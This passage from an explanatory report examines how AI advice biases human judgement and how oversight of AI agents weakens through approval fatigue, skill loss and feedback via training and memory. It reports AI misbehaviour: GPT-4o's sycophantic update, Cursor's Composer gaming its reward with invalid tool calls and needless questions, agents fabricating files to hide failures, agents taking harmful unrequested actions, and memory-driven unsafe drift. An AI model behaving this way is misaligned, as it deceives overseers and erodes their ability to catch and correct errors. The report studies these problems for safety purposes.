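The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85% of the time. Fifty people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, looked at 100 sets of three generated images, with each set shown for a second and a half, and then chose again. The share of white men among their choices rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group of 50 who looked at abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%.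 No single set of faces has a correct answer, so the experiment shows a shift towards the generator's output more clearly than a loss of accuracy.

In all the face and dot trials, the AI was still present when people gave their own answers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), however, participants in a simulated diagnosis task kept making the AI's errors after its help had ended.

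*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI gave the right answer except on samples with 60% dark cells, where it was always wrong. People who never had the AI misclassified 4% of those samples, and people who had it without a warning misclassified 35%. The researchers then told everyone the AI was off and gave them 25 more images. On samples with 60% dark cells, the first group now misclassified 6% and the second group 24%.

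The gap between the groups shrank from 31 points to 18 after the advice stopped, so more than half of the effect remained. The whole session took only about 13 minutes, though, so the effect had to last only a few minutes. People who had worked with the AI also tended to follow its bias when classifying evenly balanced samples, which have no right answer.

A third group had read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was on, they followed its bad advice almost as often as the unwarned group (32%), but once it was off, their error rate was 15%, not significantly different from people who had never used it. The evidence for such warnings is mixed, since in an earlier experiment with 175 students, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI was turned off, whatever they had read about its accuracy.

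Operators who follow the advice to answer before seeing the agent's output are protected from anchoring on it in that case. But these results suggest that after weeks of working with the agent, their first answer may already contain its bias.

### Failing to notice

After the dot experiment, participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one had, and they rated the biased one's influence about the same as that of the one with scattered errors. But by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the biased and accurate algorithms had influenced them equally.

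That last comparison is less solid than the rest because it compares a shift in one direction with a reduction in error, after rescaling both, and relies on finding no significant difference. It is safer to conclude that people who had picked up a measurable bias rated its source no higher than an algorithm that had not biased them.

People who adopt an AI's mistakes may well have noticed that it was wrong. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiment with 243 people, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They also had a fair idea of how much they had relied on it, since those who made more of its mistakes while it was on reported following it more. Many still repeated its mistakes after it was gone. An analyst at the invented company could correctly say that the agent gets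 one alert in six wrong and still have adopted its idea of a routine login.

### Advice that runs against a bias

An agent's influence also depends on what its operators already believe. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that fitted their first impressions. On their own, they tended to pick traits that earlier raters had associated with the stranger's gender. They then repeated the task with new faces, this time with recommendations that they believed came from an AI.

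People's choices became more stereotypical when the recommendations followed gender stereotypes. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias, so that people chose male-typed traits for women and female-typed traits for men. Neutral descriptions written by GPT-3.5 removed the bias in one experiment but not in the next, where the model could paraphrase the traits and participants picked the neutral ones less often.

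Allan and colleagues also found that stereotypical advice carried over into people's choices more than contrary advice did. In the second experiment, the bias in people's choices was 46% as large as the bias in the recommendations when the advice was stereotypical, and 29% as large when it was contrary. This measure includes the bias people already had, which adds to the effect of stereotypical advice and subtracts from the effect of contrary advice, so some gap would appear even if both kinds of advice moved people equally far. The gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant when GPT-3.5 put the traits into a short description, because contrary advice became more persuasive while stereotypical advice did not.

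These effects were measured only while the recommendations were on the screen, and nobody tested people's unassisted judgement afterwards. The reversal is good evidence that visible advice can overcome a bias, but it does not show that people became less biased.

### Professionals at work

Evidence from people doing their real jobs is thinner and more mixed. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an article from SickKids, the Toronto children's hospital, describes a nurse practitioner who treated children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The hospital was running a model in a silent trial, where its output was not supposed to inform care, but she began to anticipate its predictions. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

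The researchers call this "induced belief revision" and regard it as beneficial in her case. They say it can come from repeated exposure to a model's inputs and outputs, or simply from collecting and labelling the data. The case involved one clinician and no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the model and how much from three more years of practice. But it is a plausible real example of a clinician's judgement changing without any advice on the screen.

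*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial published in 2026, was a much larger test. It compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering, treatment plans, history-taking or physical examination. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

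The result is evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but weaker evidence against the kind of influence Glickman and Sharot measured. The other trials planted errors and checked whether they appeared in people's answers, while this one compared notes in general. If the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what physicians would have concluded anyway, comparing notes would not reveal whether physicians had followed them.

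Some experts also resist good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and that highly trained experts show it most. It would protect an experienced analyst from an agent's errors, but the analyst would also reject correct answers. This finding is hard to reconcile with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions more than half the time, unless trust depends heavily on the setting. Those radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

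### From the laboratory to a live queue

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public in one short session with little at stake. The faces disappeared after half a second, so participants could not look again, whereas a security analyst can open the logs. Opening the logs should reduce the agent's influence, but analysts have to actually do it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

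Other differences could make live influence stronger. The bias in the face and dot experiments was still growing when the sessions ended, and analysts work with the same agent for months. Glickman and Sharot's results don't show where, if anywhere, the bias would level off. Fatigue and fading skills may add to it. But analysts sometimes learn that an alert was a real attack, which could weaken the agent's influence, whereas the face task as described never revealed the correct answers. The AI systems in these experiments also weren't agents in this report's sense, because they classified, recommended or drew pictures but took no actions.

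Operators probably also take on an agent's bias in live operations where its errors are consistent and the truth is slow to emerge, but the percentages from the experiments do not carry over. They differed even between two experiments by the same researchers. People took on about three-quarters of the network's bias by the last block of the face task, but less than a tenth of the biased algorithm's bias in the main dot task.

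### One trip round the loop

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people mirrored the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly. It argues that this creates a feedback loop, because the resulting decisions become part of the data used to train the next model.

None of the experiments described here completed the feedback loop by feeding participants' changed judgements back into the AI. Glickman and Sharot trained their network once, on answers from people who had not interacted with it. Their dot algorithms followed fixed rules, and they used Stable Diffusion without modifying it. Allan and colleagues prepared their recommendations in advance, Vicente and Matute simulated their AI, and the physicians' trials used planted errors.

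The face experiment therefore demonstrates each step of the loop, but only one pass through it, from people to network to other people. The bias grew from about three points in the first group to just over six in the last, a loop gain of roughly two. Further passes may not double the bias again. The network enlarged it because the first group's answers were inconsistent, and people who have all worked with the same network may become more consistent with each other. Their answers would then be more biased but less noisy, so a second network might copy the bias without enlarging it much. Alternatively, the larger starting bias might outweigh the added consistency and push the second network towards calling every face sad.

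Half of that question could be answered without recruiting new participants. Glickman and Sharot have made their data public, and the people who worked with the network gave 15,000 first answers, three times as many as were used to train the original network.

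## How checking weakens when an agent is usually right

Operators with sound judgement can still let an agent's errors through when they stop applying that judgement to each case. Complacency means checking a machine less carefully because it has been reliable. Approval fatigue means paying less attention after approving many similar requests, and it can set in even with an agent nobody trusts much. Either may pass quickly, since a tired reviewer can rest and a complacent one may check more carefully after a bad failure. Lost skill takes longer to recover, because an operator who has forgotten how to read the logs has to relearn it.

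### How supervision can weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. In their account, an agent that rarely needs correcting may still ask for permission repeatedly, and its operator gets used to saying yes to keep the work moving.

When an agent is usually right, approving its requests becomes routine, and people give routine decisions less thought. Dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, offers an explanation. People mostly handle routine decisions the fast way and do not easily switch partway through a task, so they skim the one dangerous request in a long series. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that experienced developers assumed a coding agent would follow its stated plan, and that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests,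 the small automatic checks that accompany a program.

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." One reason is that supervisors lose practice. A person who used to investigate cases and now only approves conclusions looks for evidence and weighs other explanations less often. They lose track of what the system is doing, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness, and their skill at the task fades. People who start out working with an agent may never acquire that skill. When a difficult case arrives, the supervisor is less likely to notice that anything is wrong and less able to take over.

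The central problem is the irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least prepared when human help is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues apply this irony to agents, whose operators must also answer constant requests for approval and follow a large volume of plans, tool calls and intermediate results.

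This position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Its conclusion does not settle whether more errors get through, because a better agent makes fewer of them.

### A better agent with more escaped errors

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 75% of its errors, so they miss one of the four it makes each day. A year later, the agent gets only 1% of its actions wrong. Because it has done so well, the company now gives it 600 actions a day, and reviewers catch only 40% of its errors. The agent now makes six errors a day, and reviewers miss an average of 3.6 of them.

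| | At the start | A year later | A year later, had reviewers still caught 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors a day | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Errors caught a day | 3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Errors escaped a day | 1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The number of escaped errors is the number of actions times the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. The number of actions tripled, the error rate halved, and the share missed rose from 25% to 60%, a factor of 2.4. The number of escaped errors therefore rose to 3.6 times its earlier level (3 × 0.5 × 2.4).

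The risk per action barely changed, with escaped errors rising from 0.5% to 0.6% of actions over a year. A company that gets good value from 400 extra actions a day, and can cheaply reverse mistakes, might reasonably accept that. But it has gained no safety from an agent that is twice as accurate, and if a single escaped error can wipe out a customer's data, the number of escaped errors per day matters more than the rate. To hold that number at one, reviewers would have to catch five of every six errors, a higher share than they caught when they had a third as much work.

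The agent looks better than it is, as in the January-to-June example. Its reviewers used to stop about one error in every 67 actions and now stop one in every 250, so the agent seems nearly four times as reliable.

In this example, review can weaken without anyone becoming complacent. If the team has five hours a day for review and the number of actions triples over a year, the time available for each action falls from 90 seconds to 30. Some relaxation would be sensible, because when errors are half as common, a minute of equally careful review finds half as many. However, reviewers who decide how far to relax by counting the errors they catch will relax too far.

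### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. On this view, the present difficulties may be temporary, and designing permanently around them would be a mistake.

They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to follow a plan of many steps as the agent carries it out. They also cite people's reports of struggling to stay attentive, and initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that improvements in reasoning have made some failures more common, such as calls to tools that do not exist.

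The comparison with search engines is the most convincing of these replies. Writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from supervising an agent, and people's reports of their own attention do not measure how many errors they miss. Another reason for doubt is that adapting well takes feedback. Someone who follows a bad search result often finds out within minutes, but an agent's error that a reviewer misses may stay hidden for months. Reviewers who adapt to what they can see may therefore adapt in the wrong direction, like those in the example, to whom the agent looks nearly four times as reliable as before. Adaptation is more likely to help where mistakes show up quickly, as when a program crashes ten minutes after its developer approved a change.

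Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, would solve the problem. But they argue that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor its reader. A better screen also can't fully make up for fatigue from long sessions, which calls for scheduling changes such as breaks and rotation. Still, physicians who saw confidence ratings in Qazi and colleagues' trial scored better, which is some evidence that better tools help.

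The most ambitious objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will leave supervisors with no errors to catch. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people who give the ratings. In the example, with 600 actions a day and reviewers who miss 60% of errors, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.3% to keep missed errors at one a day. That would be difficult, but not impossible, for a narrow task.

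### What approval rates can and cannot reveal

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of the plans presented for approval. Neither figure alone establishes that checking weakens when an agent is usually right. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about them, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject a sound one simply because they prefer another approach.

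The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Each tester met only one dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) caught it. Even early in a session, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so accumulated fatigue cannot be the main reason. They may not have read the commands, may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened in an environment built for a study. The catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, but this comes from comparing different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the fastest to click from the start.

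Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Approval fatigue may well have led these users to change their settings.

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which a second AI system screens the agent's actions. This classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved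 sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so differences between the two groups of users or their tasks may explain part of that gap.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in how manual review performed. In an earlier, more cautious account, it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The comparison therefore favours the classifier over typical manual approval, but doesn't show how it would compare with a reviewer who reads each request carefully.

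Clinics have a related problem called alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many computer warnings stop heeding them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined how it depends on clinicians' workload, the complexity of their work and how often the same alerts recur. Separating these causes is useful for agents too, because an overloaded reviewer needs fewer requests, while one who keeps seeing the same request may need a narrow rule that handles it. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study for the idea that acceptance rates shift with fatigue. But an acceptance rate is as ambiguous in a clinic as in Claude Code, because clinicians are right to dismiss useless alerts.

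### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, where the agent proceeds without any manual approval. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

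After watching hundreds of sessions go well, these users may have become less vigilant and started letting commands run unread, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. That is compatible with more interruptions, because a newcomer can refuse a command at the prompt, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt to stop it.

Anthropic prefers to see a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This makes sense when individual steps rarely matter and the result is easy to test, as is often true of software. It would also be a better use of attention than reading hundreds of harmless commands.

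The reasons for interrupting give each side something. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which looks like active supervision. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Many interruptions are therefore not caught errors. (Claude did the sorting, from a sample of 500,000.)

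Other explanations don't involve vigilance. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings push newcomers towards approving each step, so some of the shift may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the report's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start.

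Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help, or people may have offered less. The success rate isn't enough to tell which, because Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded. On the company's public API, Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of actions from the most complex tasks. Approving every step is harder to keep up in a long task, but an early mistake also has more time to spread.

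To choose between the readings, we would need to know which turns went wrong. Suppose 20 turns in every 1,000 contain a harmful mistake. A user who interrupts 90 of those 1,000 turns at random will catch about two of the mistakes. If experienced users stop 15 before any harm is done, they are monitoring well, but if they stop only two, their extra interruptions are no evidence of vigilance. Researchers could get these counts by planting known, harmless mistakes in the sessions of users with different amounts of experience. Following the same people from their first session would separate the effect of experience from the habits of heavy users. Assigning people at random to approve steps or to monitor would test the two strategies directly.

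An approval prompt comes before the action, whereas someone monitoring the agent has to notice a problem and react while the agent is working. In the database deletion that Wang and colleagues recorded, a person had roughly nine seconds to do this. Monitoring suits work that people can undo, but it's a poor substitute for approval when they can't.

### More output than anyone can read

Monitoring also depends on whether people can keep up with what agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

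Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights figures by department for how long a person would take to read one week's output at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover about 2% of that output.

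Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of the text is intermediate working and automatic tests can check some of the code. But staff who can't read everything have to choose what to read, and however attentive they are, they will miss errors in the rest. The reviewers in the invented example are in this position, where the time available for each action fell by two-thirds.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for human input. Careful review adds to this idle time, so operators are under pressure to answer faster. One employee described a constant pressure to "move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything." Employees have responded by spending more of their sessions managing agents. This "meta-work", which includes building agents that sort other agents' requests or review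 their output, rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Sorting requests well is hard, and Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the workforce study, reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents as often as code written by people. This is some evidence that weaker checking did not let in a lot of bad code, but people reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it. Equal rates could mean that the agents' code is as good as the engineers', or that its faults are harder to find.

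All these figures come from one company, which sells the agent and whose staff face an unusual push to use it. Employees did not take up agents at random, so early adopters may have differed from those who waited. Agent hours measure the burden on people imperfectly because one person can run several agents at once, and a slow agent adds hours without producing more to read. Anthropic's data on supervision come mostly from software work. Anthropic acknowledges that people may shift from approving to monitoring more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking an answer takes the same expertise as producing it.

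### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Evidence of lost skill has to come from people working without the AI after a period of using it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study in medicine with direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for detecting growths in the bowel. They included only those that doctors performed without the system, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

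The 19 doctors, all experienced, performed 1,443 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the lower rate was still associated with the AI's arrival after adjustment for other factors.

This outcome matters to patients, but the study's design provides only weak evidence about what caused the fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and they did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods. Detection may have been falling anyway, or varying with the season. The mix of patients may also have changed, particularly if doctors used the AI more for some kinds of patient than others once they had it.

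Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, got a different result in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
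|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last, so the trial found no lasting skill loss or benefit from training with the system.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations during months when they were using the AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That is less reassuring for someone who supervises an agent every day. Their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors, because they have to step in the same day the agent fails.

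The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, since they found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it, and report that some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. Any who did not rely on the AI were unlikely to lose skill through it.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and their patients were older and more often had symptoms than at the start. The doctors judged polyp size by eye. They also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss. Together, the two studies make a short-term loss plausible,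 but there is little support for a permanent one.

Doctors in both studies still carried out every examination themselves. An analyst whose agent reads the logs may go weeks without opening one, so skill could fade further than it did in colonoscopy. Some software engineers have a similar worry. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Some feared losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code, or becoming less able to supervise the agent. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, as a talented junior's might be, and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

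These are self-reports, not a test of what people could still do unaided. Many respondents had also gained breadth by taking on work outside their speciality. That weakens supervision in a different way, because an engineer approving code in an unfamiliar field may never have had the skill to check it.

Fewer people may get the chance to learn. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, while hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. Anthropic can hire people who learned their judgement elsewhere, but the supply of such people would eventually run out if the whole industry hired this way.

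## How agents change in response to approvals, corrections and memory

An approval given without thought can affect how the agent acts later. The developer may count the approval as a success when next training the model, or the agent may save it and consult it in a similar case. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Saved notes, past examples, standing instructions and conversation history change only what the model reads before it answers.

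### Approvals as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. If approvals feed into the rating, training makes the responses people approve more likely, regardless of their reasons.

Mitchell and colleagues base their proposed loop on this. An alert reviewer may withhold approval until a plan makes sense, while a tired one accepts any fluent rationale. If the developer treats both approvals as success, training comes to favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to skim. This can happen without the developer intending it, because the developer rewards approval but wants correct actions that someone has properly checked.

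Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can write detailed plans that include its doubts and are right 95% of the time, or short, confident plans that are right 90% of the time. Careful reviewers approve exactly the plans that are right. Tired reviewers approve 85% of the detailed plans, because long plans give them more to question, and 99% of the short ones. If every reviewer is careful, detailed plans are approved more often, at 95% against 90%. If tired reviewers handle half the plans, short plans are approved more often, at 94.5% against 90%. Short plans gain the advantage once tired reviewers handle more than about 26% of the plans.

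Below that point, approvals still train the agent towards better plans despite some fatigue, but above it they train the agent towards plans that are wrong twice as often. If people also read short plans less carefully, the share of tired reviews rises further.

Mitchell and colleagues propose this loop but have not observed it, although they cite evidence for one link, that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily. They also suggest that a model could learn which failures its reviewers tend to catch, and fail where nobody checks. This is more speculative, although they cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files.

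Developers also rarely reward approval alone. Automatic tests and other ratings can outweigh it, so the effect of approval depends largely on how much weight each signal gets.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT was working as a chatbot, not an agent, but developers can also train agents on user ratings.

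OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI described this as an early assessment, and its accounts include no test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

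Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and no pre-release test measured it. The standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

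The trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had been trained to earn good ratings. The expert testers' doubts were better evidence because they did not depend on whether users liked the answers.

User feedback also helped to correct the error. After two days of monitoring early use, including user reports, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help where people later regret being flattered, but people can also stay satisfied with bad advice.

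The episode is good evidence that ratings can help push a live model in the wrong direction, but weaker evidence for the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The change came in a single update, and the problem seems to have been that people liked agreeable answers, not that they were too tired to read them.

### A coding agent retrained on its users' responses

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor uses users' responses to train its coding model, Composer. The company turns the responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases a new version, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

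Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores through the same process. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

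Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and are stricter than a benchmark. The two gains in the live comparison partly support this. But users' responses did not stop the unnecessary questions. The questions scored better under a reward built partly from those responses, and engineers had to intervene. The first gain is also ambiguous in the same way as an approval rate, since an edit can stay in the code because nobody read it.

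### How memory changes behaviour

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested how saving and reusing past work changed three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network of connected devices. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Whether this helped depended on what the agent was allowed to store.

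| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. The strict check represents a human reviewer, but the researchers simulated it by comparing the agent's work with the right answer, and real reviewers would do worse. Reviewers who approved everything would produce the results in the second row, where two of the three agents did clearly worse than if they had learned nothing new. The differences were small for the network agent, whose task is closest to alert triage.

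### How one approval becomes a precedent

At the invented alert-triage company, a single careless approval could spread in six steps:

1. The agent proposes closing an unbooked remote login as "routine support". An analyst approves this without opening the logs.
2. The software saves the alert, the verdict and the approval. The record does not mention that nobody checked.
3. Another unbooked login arrives. The agent finds the saved case and proposes the same verdict, citing the earlier approval.
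4. A second analyst sees that a colleague accepted this answer before, and approves it quickly. The next search finds two precedents.
5. A program that condenses old cases into rules writes "close remote-support logins as routine". The condition that someone must have booked a session has disappeared.
6. Someone discovers the first mistake and deletes that record, but the later cases and the rule remain.

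Researchers have found evidence for several of these steps separately. The first may not require an approval. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which a user ignored an assistant's suggestion and asked when their passport expired. The memory software saved the suggestion as the user's own preference. In another case, the software stored what the user had and had not accepted, but failed to retrieve it when it was needed.

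*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes something close to the third step. In one of its simulations, a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The paper concludes that one such incident can trigger a change in behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests of 11 models in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which unsafe behaviour rose sharply once agents could store their past successes.

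*More Memory, Worse Agents* examined the last two steps by comparing agents that saved the rules they derived from past work with agents that used each rule once and discarded it. On simulated household tasks, a weaker model succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded its rules and 27% when it kept them. A stronger model succeeded 96% of the time when it discarded them and 93% when it kept them. Deleting a bad rule does not change the records of work done under it, so the agent can derive the same rule again. The paper's evidence that this happens is a correlation between old and new rules. None of these studies followed the whole sequence with real operators.

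### How long a wrong precedent lasts

How far one wrong precedent spreads depends on how often analysts catch its copies. Suppose the company's file contains ten saved cases of unbooked logins, one with the wrong verdict. For each new case, the agent picks a saved case at random and copies its verdict. If an analyst catches a wrong verdict, the software saves the right one instead. This example is invented, and a real agent would also use its own knowledge.

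| Wrong verdicts that analysts catch | Average wrong cases once the file holds 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 5% | 80 |
| 50% | 10 |

The middle row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, checking barely helps, and the one wrong case grows to an average of 80.

Even good checking reduces errors in the file slowly. If analysts catch half the wrong verdicts, the loop gain is 0.5. Monthly retraining on fresh labels alone would then cut an error to below a tenth of its size in four rounds. The same reduction takes about 990 alerts in the file, because every old case stays there and the agent keeps copying it.

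Chance also matters a lot when nobody checks, because the verdicts copied early on become the examples for everything later. Companies starting with the same file would average 100 wrong cases, but about one in 13 would end up with more than 250.

### Corrections that go too far

Memory can also make corrections last, so that the feedback loop reduces errors. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes software that detects users' complaints to an agent and updates the agent's memory so that it repeats fewer mistakes. The software also tries to judge which corrections should last, because an agent can turn a passing remark into a permanent rule. For example, an analyst might tell the agent to ignore odd logins from one office this week while that office moves its servers. If the saved note leaves out "this week", the agent will keep ignoring them after the week ends.

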